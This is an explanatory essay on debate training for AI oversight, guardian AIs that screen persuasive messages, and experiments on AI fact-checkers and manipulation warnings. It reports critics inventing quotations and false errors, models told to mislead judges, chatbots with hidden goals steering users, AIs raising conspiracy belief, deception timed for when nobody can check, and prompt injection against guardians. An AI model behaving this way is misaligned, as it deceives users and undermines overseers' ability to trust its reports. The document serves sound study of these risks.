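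An extra round made no difference when the critic had not had such training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave weaker AI judges solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and asked whether each solution was right. The solver argued for its own solution, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree. The researchers measured how accurately the judges would have assigned rewards, but did not use the results to train any model.

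The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the gain came from catching mistakes, as judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and further exchanges rarely changed a verdict. These critics had never learned to invent quotations, so there was probably less for a reply to correct.

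In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. The judges also stopped checking for themselves once they had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one judge, the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised what each side had said instead. The researchers can't say whether a good critic or a diligent judge matters more, because each of the five pairings had both or neither. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their later summary, adds that the three successful pairings also improved on mathematics.

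A critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones is not enough if it can't persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with the true answers and rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, which it learned to do reasonably well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too erratic.

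### Whether the critic has to learn too

A developer could save work by training only the solver and not the critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this by selecting from a model's outputs instead of changing the model. The model wrote dozens of solutions, critiques and replies for each question, and the researchers looked at which solutions a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's ratings alone reduced accuracy. Adding a critique fixed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain.

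In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did about as badly as having no critic, or worse. The two findings may be compatible, because selection can only pick from what a model would already write, while a solver in a long training run can learn habits that work on every question. It can also learn to get past a critic that never changes, just as it learns to get past a judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent.

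### Debaters instructed to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training then returned its peak accuracy to about the usual level, even without a critic, because the judge was right often enough that solving the problem brought more reward than following the instruction. As before, the critic kept the judge accurate for longer.

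When the researchers told both solver and critic to mislead the weaker judge, the critic claimed to find nonexistent arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. The solver's peak accuracy was still about the same. This is encouraging, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than an aim the model has acquired itself, and a model with such an aim might give right answers in training and wrong ones later.

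### What this says about human judges

Using mathematics problems let the researchers see when the judge was wrong, but it may also have made the judge's job easier, because a disputed step in a calculation is either valid or not. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning where no fact settles the matter, as with value judgements or open-ended research. Their test was harder than necessary in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. Exposing a faulty step was not enough for a critic to win, since the answer could still be right.

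Training found the weaknesses of a machine judge. Few people would accept a solution because it contained the words "The judge is convinced". But jargon and padding, among other things, can sway people, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn to exploit this in the same way. The formula from Lyu and colleagues suggests that the model would start with habits that models already have and people often reward. Long, confident answers are a likely example, though nobody has tested the formula on human judges.

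AI judges can also respond to debate differently from people, and from one another. Carro and colleagues, whose human judges improved, found that the same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Developers can't assume that a format that works for one judge will work for another.

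Human verdicts vary with mood, attention and prior belief, and this variation may matter more in training than in a single debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that small amounts of noise in a judge's feedback can make what the debaters learn disproportionately less accurate. It also finds that having debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate. But cooperating debaters could agree on a lie, which is why Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward.

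Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't expect people to judge these debates, partly because a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens. In their plan, people write the rules, audit the results and revise the procedure, while one generation of AI judges the next. Human judgement would depend on how well the audits work, and an auditor who can't solve the problems faces the same difficulty as the judge.

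The experiment also did not establish how debate training affects a model's honesty outside debates. The same model plays solver and critic, so while it learns to give right answers as the solver, it may also be learning to invent quotations as the critic. After training, the developer discards the critic's statements but keeps the model that wrote them. Kenton and colleagues measured the model's performance in mathematics and the judge's accuracy, but left the effect of debate training on deception and scheming to later work.

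## Guardian AIs that screen what other AI systems say

Debate training happens inside an AI company before anyone uses the model, so it doesn't protect people from an AI that someone else has trained to persuade. Most messages from such an AI arrive without a second AI to answer them. A guardian AI would be that second AI, working for the person who receives the message.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively lists several such protections. Personal assistants could help people evaluate arguments from other AIs. People might have to use a guardian or a special interface when dealing with a system capable of extreme persuasion, or with surroundings that such a system has significantly changed. Interfaces could also limit how much AI propaganda people see. Until these more targeted defences are ready, there could be restrictions on any release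 of extreme persuasive abilities.

Surroundings matter in the story of the politician and the accused adviser because a guardian that screened only the AI's own messages would miss the chief of staff's remark and the constituents' emails, which the AI had also influenced.

A ban on the most persuasive AI systems can work without anyone having to recognise manipulation, but it also silences honest persuaders and doesn't stop people who ignore it. An interface might reduce a video call with a charming simulated face to a short list of claims, which would remove the charm but leave any misleading selection of facts. A guardian AI has to understand the content it screens, which takes much more skill than either of the other approaches requires.

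### What a guardian could do with one message

If the politician's guardian received the fabricated think-tank report, it could begin by checking where the claims came from. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines a tool for this in *Design Sketches* (2025). The tool would break a document into single claims, trace each citation back to the original data, and look for sources that only cite one another. A related tool would highlight emotive language, selective quotation and misused statistics, with a one-line explanation of each.

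Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to highlight. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests a test for articles that mislead with true statements. Researchers would choose related questions with undisputed answers, such as how much wheat Iowa produces according to government statistics, and check whether the article led readers to answer them wrongly. A guardian could run a similar test by predicting what its user would believe after reading. If it predicted that the politician would believe the adviser had been wrong about every foreign crisis, it could supply the cases where he was right.

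The guardian could also say that the sender is probably trying to get the adviser dismissed. It could then make the best case for keeping him, which the accusing AI had no reason to do.

If the politician was about to act anyway, the guardian could advise waiting. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "guardian angel" that watches a person's email, chats and documents for decisions they may regret. Depending on how serious the problem looked, it would do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask a question, give an explicit warning or, if the user had opted in, alert someone they trust. The design mostly addresses people's own mistakes, such as sending an angry email, but the same steps would suit a decision that someone else was pushing them towards.

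Finally, the guardian could block the message. This makes sense for fraud but is risky for arguments, because a person who never sees a message can't discover that the guardian was wrong about it. The guardian would then control the counter-evidence, as the AI adviser did in the story. If the guardian adds a note beside the text instead, the reader can still see the message and disagree with the guardian.

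### Whether a defender can match an attacker

A guardian is of little use if manipulating people is much easier than noticing manipulation. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, argued that the two take about the same skill. He made this argument in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI.

Dai asked how people could avoid manipulative content without retreating into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs. Christiano expected people to ignore most messages from strangers, and thought an attacker usually couldn't force words in front of someone. He thought senders would often have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so they would face a penalty even if the victim noticed the attack only afterwards. He also expected automated systems to read most messages first and tell him what effect the sender intended.

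If an attacker chooses a message because it will probably make the reader do something for a reason they wouldn't endorse on reflection, a defender of equal ability can predict the same effect. This is clearest when the attacker drafts many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, since the defender will give that message the same high score. Christiano still thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, as he thought cybersecurity might be, even though it didn't seem particularly hard in principle.

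He then described a simple case where the defence must work. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the judgement they actually reach. Their AI tries to act on X but can only observe X′, so it makes a best estimate of X, called X″. An attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping that this will also distort X″.

If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect to push X″ in any particular direction. Writing A for the attacker's information and E for an average over everything the attacker is unsure of,

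E[X″ | A, M] = E[X | A].

Whatever message the attacker sends, the attacker's best prediction of the AI's estimate equals its own best estimate of what the person would ideally think. If the attacker could foresee that the AI's estimate would be too high, the AI could foresee this too and would already have lowered its estimate.

Suppose a person rates a policy from 0 to 100, and both AIs know that message M raises people's ratings by 10 points. If the person reads M and answers 70, the AI treats the answer as 60. Christiano adds that the AI would know when a message had made the person's judgement less informative. In an extreme case, M makes the person answer 90 whatever they would otherwise have thought. The AI then learns nothing from the answer and keeps its earlier estimate.

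This result protects the AI's estimate, and therefore what the AI does on the person's behalf, but the person still believes 70. To protect their judgement, the guardian has to explain the message or intercept it. An attacker that can't steer the AI may still be able to stop it from listening to its user. After enough extreme messages, the AI would have good reason to ignore the user's opinions, even though it is supposed to preserve human judgement.

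Christiano mentioned several complications himself. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and an AI that defers to its user should do more than treat the user's opinion as evidence. Attackers may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

### Manipulation that looks like honest conversation

Dai described an attack in which someone tells their AI to keep talking to Christiano until he converts to some religion, ideology or moral theory and spreads it to his friends. The AI must also avoid anything his filters might flag. Each message would look like part of a normal discussion about right and wrong. Dai asked for an example sentence that a guardian might say about one of these messages.

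Christiano replied that if the attack relied on a false claim, the guardian could explain the error, and if it relied on a threat, the guardian could help him stick to his policy on threats. But Dai was thinking of philosophical errors that neither Christiano nor his AI could detect. Nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and avoiding these errors might require that knowledge.

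The argument from equal skill has a gap. An attacker only has to predict whether a message will convince the reader, whereas a defender must also decide whether the reader would be wrong to be convinced. That decision is easy for a fraudulent invoice, but it may be most of the difficulty for a moral theory.

Christiano suggested that a defender could still notice a pattern in the messages of an attacker that thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always sends the one that best supports its conclusion. One such message proves nothing, but over many messages the defender would see that they all favoured the same conclusion. If the attacker picks the best of five each time, its message supports the conclusion more strongly than an honest speaker's typical message 31 times out of 32, while an honest speaker's does so about half the time. If the messages were independent, the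 attacker would send ten such messages in a row 73% of the time, and an honest speaker would do so about once in 1,024.

However, the defender has to know what an honest speaker would typically say. If the conclusion is true, an honest person may have ten good arguments for it and send the same messages as the attacker. The defender can't see the drafts that the attacker threw away, just as the reader in the earlier example couldn't see the 12 unfavourable studies. Christiano accepted this, but thought the problem arose only when the right conclusion depended on things that other people knew but he and his AI didn't, or when he wanted to defer to a process that involved other people. That exception seems large, because people learn much of their ethics and politics from one another.

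Dai also considered a filter that predicts what each speaker would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a sign that an attacker has manipulated the speaker. Anyone who changed their mind in an unexpected direction would look suspicious. Dai's own AI might warn him that voicing a new idea would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him. People's moral views would come to depend on what the filters predicted and let through. If the filters started out poor, people might never be able to improve them together, since any suggested improvement could be an attack.

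Christiano preferred to judge a message's effects rather than its speaker, but agreed that in the case Dai described, his approach would end up much like this filter. The two had been discussing partly different problems. Christiano had been thinking of people going about their business during a short and dangerous period of technological change. They could put off hard moral questions until it was over, and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was more worried that people wouldn't wait, and would keep arguing online while telling their AIs not to protect them.

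That worry seems justified, since people already discuss politics with chatbots every week. Christiano's argument gives good reason to hope that guardians can protect people from scams, threats and false statements of fact. Dai's objection is strongest on questions of value, where a guardian has no agreed answer to check claims against.

### Unequal opponents

The guardian may also be weaker than the attacker. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes a personal AI that learns to imitate one user's values and preferences, and screens every message for sophisticated attacks. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, expects such guardians to keep up with attackers through regular upgrades and a natural advantage for defenders. Some commenters were sceptical. One pointed out that ordinary people's computers can't run even the best freely available models, which are behind the leading commercial ones.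 Users could rent a stronger model in a data centre, but anyone who broke in could turn the guardian against them.

Attackers could also practise on a guardian that millions of people use. They could buy a copy, try messages on it until one got through, and send that message to all its users. Bostrom and Shulman note a similar risk for digital minds with exact copies, where someone could experiment on one copy, perfect an attack and then use it on all the others. Guardians that differed from user to user would make such attacks harder, which is a good reason to personalise them.

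A guardian can itself be attacked, because it has to read hostile text. Attackers can hide instructions in a document, and an AI that reads the document may obey them. This is known as prompt injection. Gwern blames it on general-purpose assistants, which will do almost anything for almost anyone, and argues that a model of one particular person would treat as absurd a request to email that person's passwords to a stranger. One commenter replied that attackers would change their approach, for example by disguising their text as new information about what the user wanted. Personalisation would probably stop some attacks and invite others. A hijacked guardian would do less damage if it could only add notes to messages, not delete or answer them.

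Christiano's deposits work even when the defender is weaker. Suppose a sender forfeits £100 whenever a victim proves manipulation, and victims succeed one time in ten. Each manipulative message then costs £10 on average, so a million would cost £10 million. That would discourage mass campaigns, but not someone trying to persuade a single politician.

### When trust in a guardian is justified

People who use a guardian still have to trust an AI. Bostrom and Shulman point out that making an honest AI may require solving the whole problem of alignment. Even then, experts would find it hard to verify that the AI was honest, and everyone else would find it hard to know whether the experts were right. They suggest that chains of trust could help. One person might trust a university and another a church, each with specialists able to verify a different AI. If the AIs agreed on an answer, both people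 would have reason to accept it, even though neither could check an AI themselves.

Shulman develops this idea in the 80,000 Hours interview. If ChatGPT recommends regulations that favour its maker, OpenAI, people will reasonably doubt the advice. But political leaders could use AIs that their own allies had built or audited. Computer scientists on the left and on the right could each train a model to make accurate predictions, examine its inner workings to find out what it treats as true, and compare the results. Shulman expects such models to agree on matters of fact, much as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the models shared errors. Shulman also concedes that other people would build deceptive systems and describe them in the same way, and that a bystander might be unable to tell the difference.

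Forecasts offer a more direct test because people eventually find out who was right. Developers could train a model on data up to a certain date and reward it for predicting what happened next. But history happened only once, and many of its outcomes are related. A model that has learned about the 2008 recession can infer something about unemployment that year, so predicting it no longer shows much foresight. Shulman suggests also using predictions about a million individual workers, whose lives are more independent of one another.

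An AI adviser that lies only when nobody can check can still have an excellent record. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, most people accepted a wrong answer from an AI whose record had been perfect. Publishing such records could make people more vulnerable to an AI that waits for the right moment to deceive them.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, proposes a more direct test. A team would try to make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible about events one to twelve months away, and researchers would see whether the people it advised noticed. If those people made terrible forecasts, everyone should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead people about the more distant future, where mistakes would be corrected much later. Finnveden adds that such an AI could probably also mislead people about the near future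 in rare, high-stakes situations it could recognise.

In prioritising work on AI and human understanding, Finnveden would avoid anything that greater computing power will soon make obsolete or that companies already have strong reasons to do, such as building better general-purpose agents. The projects he favours include experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking up a question, help people find the truth when they can't easily check it. They also include using AI to write and resolve huge numbers of forecasting questions. He wants AI companies and governments to see impressive results early, because they will control the strongest models and make some of the most important decisions. He considers the social side of the problem, including independent organisations that test how truthful AIs are, no less important than the technical side.

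One of his goals is asymmetric persuasion, his term for an AI being much better at convincing people of true things than of things in general. The AI in the last puzzle experiment did badly by this standard, since it persuaded most people even when it was wrong. A good guardian would increase this advantage for true claims in every AI its user talked to.

### A guardian that serves its maker

The companies best able to build guardians also have their own interests. Gwern argues that commercial chatbots serve their owners, who make money from subscriptions and advertising and would rather replace workers than make them more capable. Forethought suggests that a company might also introduce bias unintentionally, by training a model partly on the company's profits without thinking about how this would distort what the model tells people. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber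 expects AI companies to have a strong incentive to play down the catastrophic risks of AI. He also expects many groups to advertise their systems as truthful whether or not they are.

Researchers can test for some of this. One method, which Forethought calls a flip test, is to give an AI two versions of the same situation with the names swapped. For example, a guardian might assess a misleading advertisement from its own maker and then the same advertisement from a rival. If it is consistently harsher on the rival, it is biased. Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't simply train their models to pass them.

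Finnveden suggests testing users instead, by having people talk to an AI about a subject and then answer questions on related topics. If they did worse than people who hadn't talked to it, the AI would probably be misleading them. This seems the more useful test for a guardian, because it would detect omissions and slanted emphasis even if nobody could identify the sentence responsible. Finnveden also thinks it may be worth banning payments to developers for making their AIs more favourable to the payer.

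People could avoid relying on large companies by running their own guardian, but it would probably be weaker. A weaker guardian might satisfy someone who mainly fears subtle advertising, but it might not satisfy a head of government who expects attacks from another state's best models.

### Locking in a false belief

Even a loyal guardian could do harm if its user wanted protection from the truth. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that people who are certain of their religion or politics might ask an AI to help them stay faithful to it, though hardly anyone would choose a service that openly promised to lie to them. The AI could manage their news and social life and give them reasons to dismiss opposing arguments. One of its first steps might be to stop them from thinking about how they had set it up.

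AI could also make fringe beliefs easier to sustain. Few scientists will defend the view that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so its supporters have had trouble producing convincing material. With cheap AI labour, they could produce as much as they liked. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding and that they will mostly come to agree about facts. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that most people he knows would find it creepy to cut themselves off from contrary information.

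Guardians would make this kind of epistemic lock-in easier, because they would already be keeping persuasive messages away from people. Dai worried that people might ask their AIs to protect their values from drifting when neither the people nor the AIs could tell drift from progress. A guardian told to preserve people's earlier opinions about gay marriage could have treated every argument for it as an attack.

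A user's wishes can also conflict over time. A commenter on *Guardian Angels* described someone losing their faith or thinking of ending a marriage, who would first want help to stay and later want help to leave. If a guardian always obeys the earlier wish, the person can't change their mind, but always obeying the latest wish offers no protection once a manipulator has changed it. Some compromise is possible, such as a waiting period before major changes, but no rule can determine in every case which wish is the person's own.

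Governments could do this to whole populations. Shulman imagines a ruling party that measures officials' loyalty and uses AI to raise their scores. The most convinced officials rise to the top and demand still more loyalty, until the leaders themselves believe things that damage the regime. He suggests warning such governments that they could delude themselves, and denying them access to powerful models for this kind of persuasion. Freely available models would make that restriction hard to enforce.

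It is unclear whether such beliefs would last for ever. Forethought argues that poor information makes it harder to recognise better sources, so a bad start can reinforce itself. It also notes that people aren't infinitely suggestible, that reality limits how far their beliefs can stray, and that societies have usually found new ways of establishing the truth after the old ones failed. But it fears that societies adapt at human speed while AI moves much faster.

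Bostrom and Shulman think there may be a chance to agree on standards for honest AI before anyone knows what it will conclude. People on opposite sides of a factual dispute both expect an accurate system to prove them right, so both have a reason to support one now. After an AI contradicts a cherished belief, the people who hold that belief may reject the AI and demand one that agrees with them. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against early choices that could leave people with no desire to reverse them. A guardian might therefore let any instruction to filter out opposing views expire after a few months, and require the user to hear the other side before renewing it.

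### Who gets protection

Forethought estimates the cost of checking everything a person reads for misleading rhetoric. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour gets through about 600 sentences. If an AI makes five checks on each sentence and uses 1,000 tokens per check, checking an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model.

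Sharing the results of an analysis makes it much cheaper per reader. If 10,000 people read the same article, a $100 analysis costs each of them one cent. But when an AI writes a message for a single person, that person or their employer must pay for the whole analysis. Public propaganda may therefore become cheap to check well before private persuasion does.

Gwern would sell guardians to chief executives and researchers first and to other people later. Christiano expected the people easiest to manipulate to "drop out" of influencing the future for a time, and hoped governments would keep caring for them. Even a temporary loss of their influence would be serious in a democracy, because those people vote. Finnveden stresses that AI companies, governments and opposition parties should get powerful tools of this kind at about the same time, so they can check one another.

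### Dependence

Gwern describes a great-aunt who had received so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself to answer the phone. Her daughter screened all her calls. When Gwern needed to ask the great-aunt a favour before a long trip, her voicemail was always full, and the only way to reach her was through the daughter. Gwern expects to be in a similar position within a few years, as AI-written deception improves.

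The arrangement protected the great-aunt from fraud, but it also made her daughter responsible for much of her contact with the world. A guardian AI could take on the same role for someone who can still think perfectly well. Forethought warns that people who leave more of their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically. Finnveden adds that if AIs make all the important decisions, people will have less reason to hold sensible beliefs. They would also be less likely to notice if the guardian began to fail.

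How serious this becomes probably depends on what the guardian does. The short notice that Orchinik and Rand tested helped people resist a persuasive AI while still leaving the thinking to them. A guardian that explains why a statistic is misleading may likewise teach its user to spot the next one, whereas the user learns nothing if it silently deletes the message. But explanations take time to read, and people who get hundreds of messages a day will be tempted to let the guardian decide.

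Forethought prefers tools that inform people over tools that constrain them, and suggests that some should stay inactive until the user asks for help. It also thinks people would tolerate an always-on guardian only if it were highly reliable, because frequent false alarms would be annoying.

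## How reliable AI systems are as checkers of claims

A guardian AI is useful only if its warnings are usually right and people act on them. Three experiments from 2026 tested such warnings on people a chatbot was trying to steer.

### Warnings during a conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI that read the conversation and could send them private advice. The warden could not block messages or see the first AI's reasoning.

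The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and that result could be due to chance. But when the AI was honest, the warden lowered the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for attempts to steer the decision.

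Whether the warden helps overall depends on how often people meet a dishonest AI. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, these figures imply that the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one in five conversations involves a hidden goal (8.6 ÷ (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20). For most people, the share is probably well below that. False alarms may do less harm than this calculation assumes, though, because people who refused the coding assistant a whole folder often offered it a single file instead.

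The researchers also simulated 16,212 conversations with AI models in place of the users. Without a warden, the attacker achieved its hidden goal 34.7% of the time. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the attacker cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging for people whose warden is weaker than the attacker. But no single model predicted how real people would decide, and the attackers had not practised getting past a warden.

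*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested a similar monitor in the form of a cartoon dog that barked at suspicious messages. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, slipped in topics they hadn't asked about and praised a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than its neighbour. People with no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Short warnings that people could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to each warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. A briefing before the conversation had no significant effect.

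Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, although they could at any time. The warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Each group had about 30 people, so the comparison between types of warning is uncertain.

The largest effect comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In this study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was steering them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. Some saw labels on the manipulative replies that highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the likely motive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without labels.

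The labels came from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which a real guardian could not see. The researchers had first piloted an AI classifier that read only the conversation, but it agreed with two human annotators barely more often than chance. The two humans agreed with each other only moderately. The experiment therefore shows what accurate labels could achieve, though the pilot suggests they are hard to produce.

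The DISARM participants also saw a general notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a fixed notice of this kind halved political persuasion without a second AI. Neither DISARM nor the warden study tested a notice alone on people, so some of their success may have come simply from making people more wary. In the warden simulations, telling the model playing the user to be sceptical worked fairly well, but several wardens did better, and the content of their advice seemed to matter.

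### Correcting a belief afterwards

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. People explained why they believed a theory, and the AI answered those reasons with counter-evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) replicates the result and finds that the effect depends on the AI presenting facts and evidence. The effect also persists when people are told in advance that the AI will try to change their minds, so an honest checker does not need to hide what it is doing.

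The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (a retitled version of a paper mentioned earlier), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of the model with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard version had similar effects. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favour.

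Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant who was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour became 99% sure after the first conversation and was 10% sure after the second.

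This experiment is the best evidence that a second AI can undo the influence of a first, but the conditions were ideal. People received the correction immediately, and the experimenters had told them which AI to believe. Outside a laboratory, someone might hear two AIs accuse each other of lying, with nobody to vouch for either.

Costello and colleagues also told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The effect of its arguments for conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of its arguments against them stayed at 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. The remaining effect of its arguments for conspiracies came partly from true statements arranged to mislead.

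Among newer models told to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but a user being corrected by a chatbot cannot see its instructions.

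The one sign of an advantage for the truth was that conversations debunking a theory changed what people said they would post on social media much more than conversations promoting one did. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

AI can correct people without teaching them to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over several weeks and found that AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points. By the fourth week, however, their unaided judgement of new items was 15.3 points worse.

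### Verdicts on headlines

An early experiment on AI fact-checking found no overall benefit. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13.

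People who saw the chatbot's verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, though fact-checks written by humans did help. Belief in the true headlines that the chatbot called false dropped by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by about 9.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses these data, counts every "unsure" as an error and puts the chatbot's accuracy at 52%. But a reader who believed every headline except those the chatbot called false would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. The verdicts contained useful information that participants failed to extract. *Beyond AI advice* proposes having people and AI judge independently and then combining their answers, instead of showing people the AI's advice.

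Later chatbots that can search the web are much better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check headlines with versions of GPT-5.1 set up to use either left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. Depending on the version and the experiment, the chatbot correctly judged 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones. Its political slant made little difference to how much people followed it.

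Participants also followed the chatbot when it was wrong. They rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale. Their trust in a true headline rose by about one point when the chatbot confirmed it and fell by about one point when the chatbot called it false. Their trust in a false headline rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when the chatbot endorsed it.

These accuracy rates may overstate how reliably the chatbot checks claims. The false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the researchers told the chatbot to consult such sites where possible, so it could often look up an answer a human had already found. Claims that nobody has checked yet would probably be harder.

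### When following a checker helps

A checker can err by rejecting true claims or accepting false ones. How much each error matters depends on how many of the claims are false. The table is for a hypothetical reader who would otherwise believe everything and who always adopts the checker's verdict. The second and third rows use the lowest and highest accuracy rates that He and colleagues reported, and the last row is invented.

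| Checker | Wrong about true claims | Wrong about false claims | Reader is right if half the claims are false | Reader is right if a tenth are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Lowest 2026 rates | 20% | 15% | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| Highest 2026 rates | 9% | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Cautious checker | 2% | 40% | 79% | 94% |

All three checkers help a great deal when half the claims are false. When only a tenth are false, a reader who relies on the least accurate checker makes more mistakes than one who believes every claim. Out of 1,000 claims, that checker catches 85 of the 100 false ones but also rejects 180 of the 900 true ones. The cautious checker misses many false claims but is the most useful because it rarely rejects a true one.

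In general, following a checker beats believing everything if

share of claims that are false × chance of catching a false claim > share that are true × chance of rejecting a true claim.

By this rule, the three checkers start to help when about 19%, 9% and 3% of claims are false. Hugo Mercier estimates that fake news makes up at most 3% of the information on social networks. At that level, too few claims would be false for a checker with either of the 2026 error rates to help if it ran on every claim. It makes more sense to consult such a checker about claims that already look doubtful, since more of those will be false.

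Real readers do not believe everything, so a checker has to improve on their own judgement, which is harder than improving on the judgement of someone who believes every claim. But if believing a lie would cost someone their savings and doubting a true message would only mean making a phone call, they should accept many more false alarms.

### Checking posts on social media

Many people already use AI to check doubtful posts. On the social network X, users can ask the chatbot Grok about any post, and *Asking Grok* (2026) finds that they mainly want information or verification. X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

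Grok checks many posts that the volunteers do not. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and finds that 84.4% had no note of any kind. Only 968 displayed a note, and just 55 of those did so before someone first asked Grok. For most of the posts, Grok's answer was therefore the only check available when readers wanted one. When the posts are weighted by likes, Grok judged about half of them to be true, so the mix may be closer to the half-false column of the table than to the other. These figures show how much people use Grok but don't measure how often it is right.

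X also lets AI systems write Community Notes, which human volunteers then rate. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all rated the AI's notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest among right-wing raters. Raters were also more likely to describe the AI's language as neutral and its sources as good.

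Even so, only 13% of the AI's notes gained enough support to appear publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

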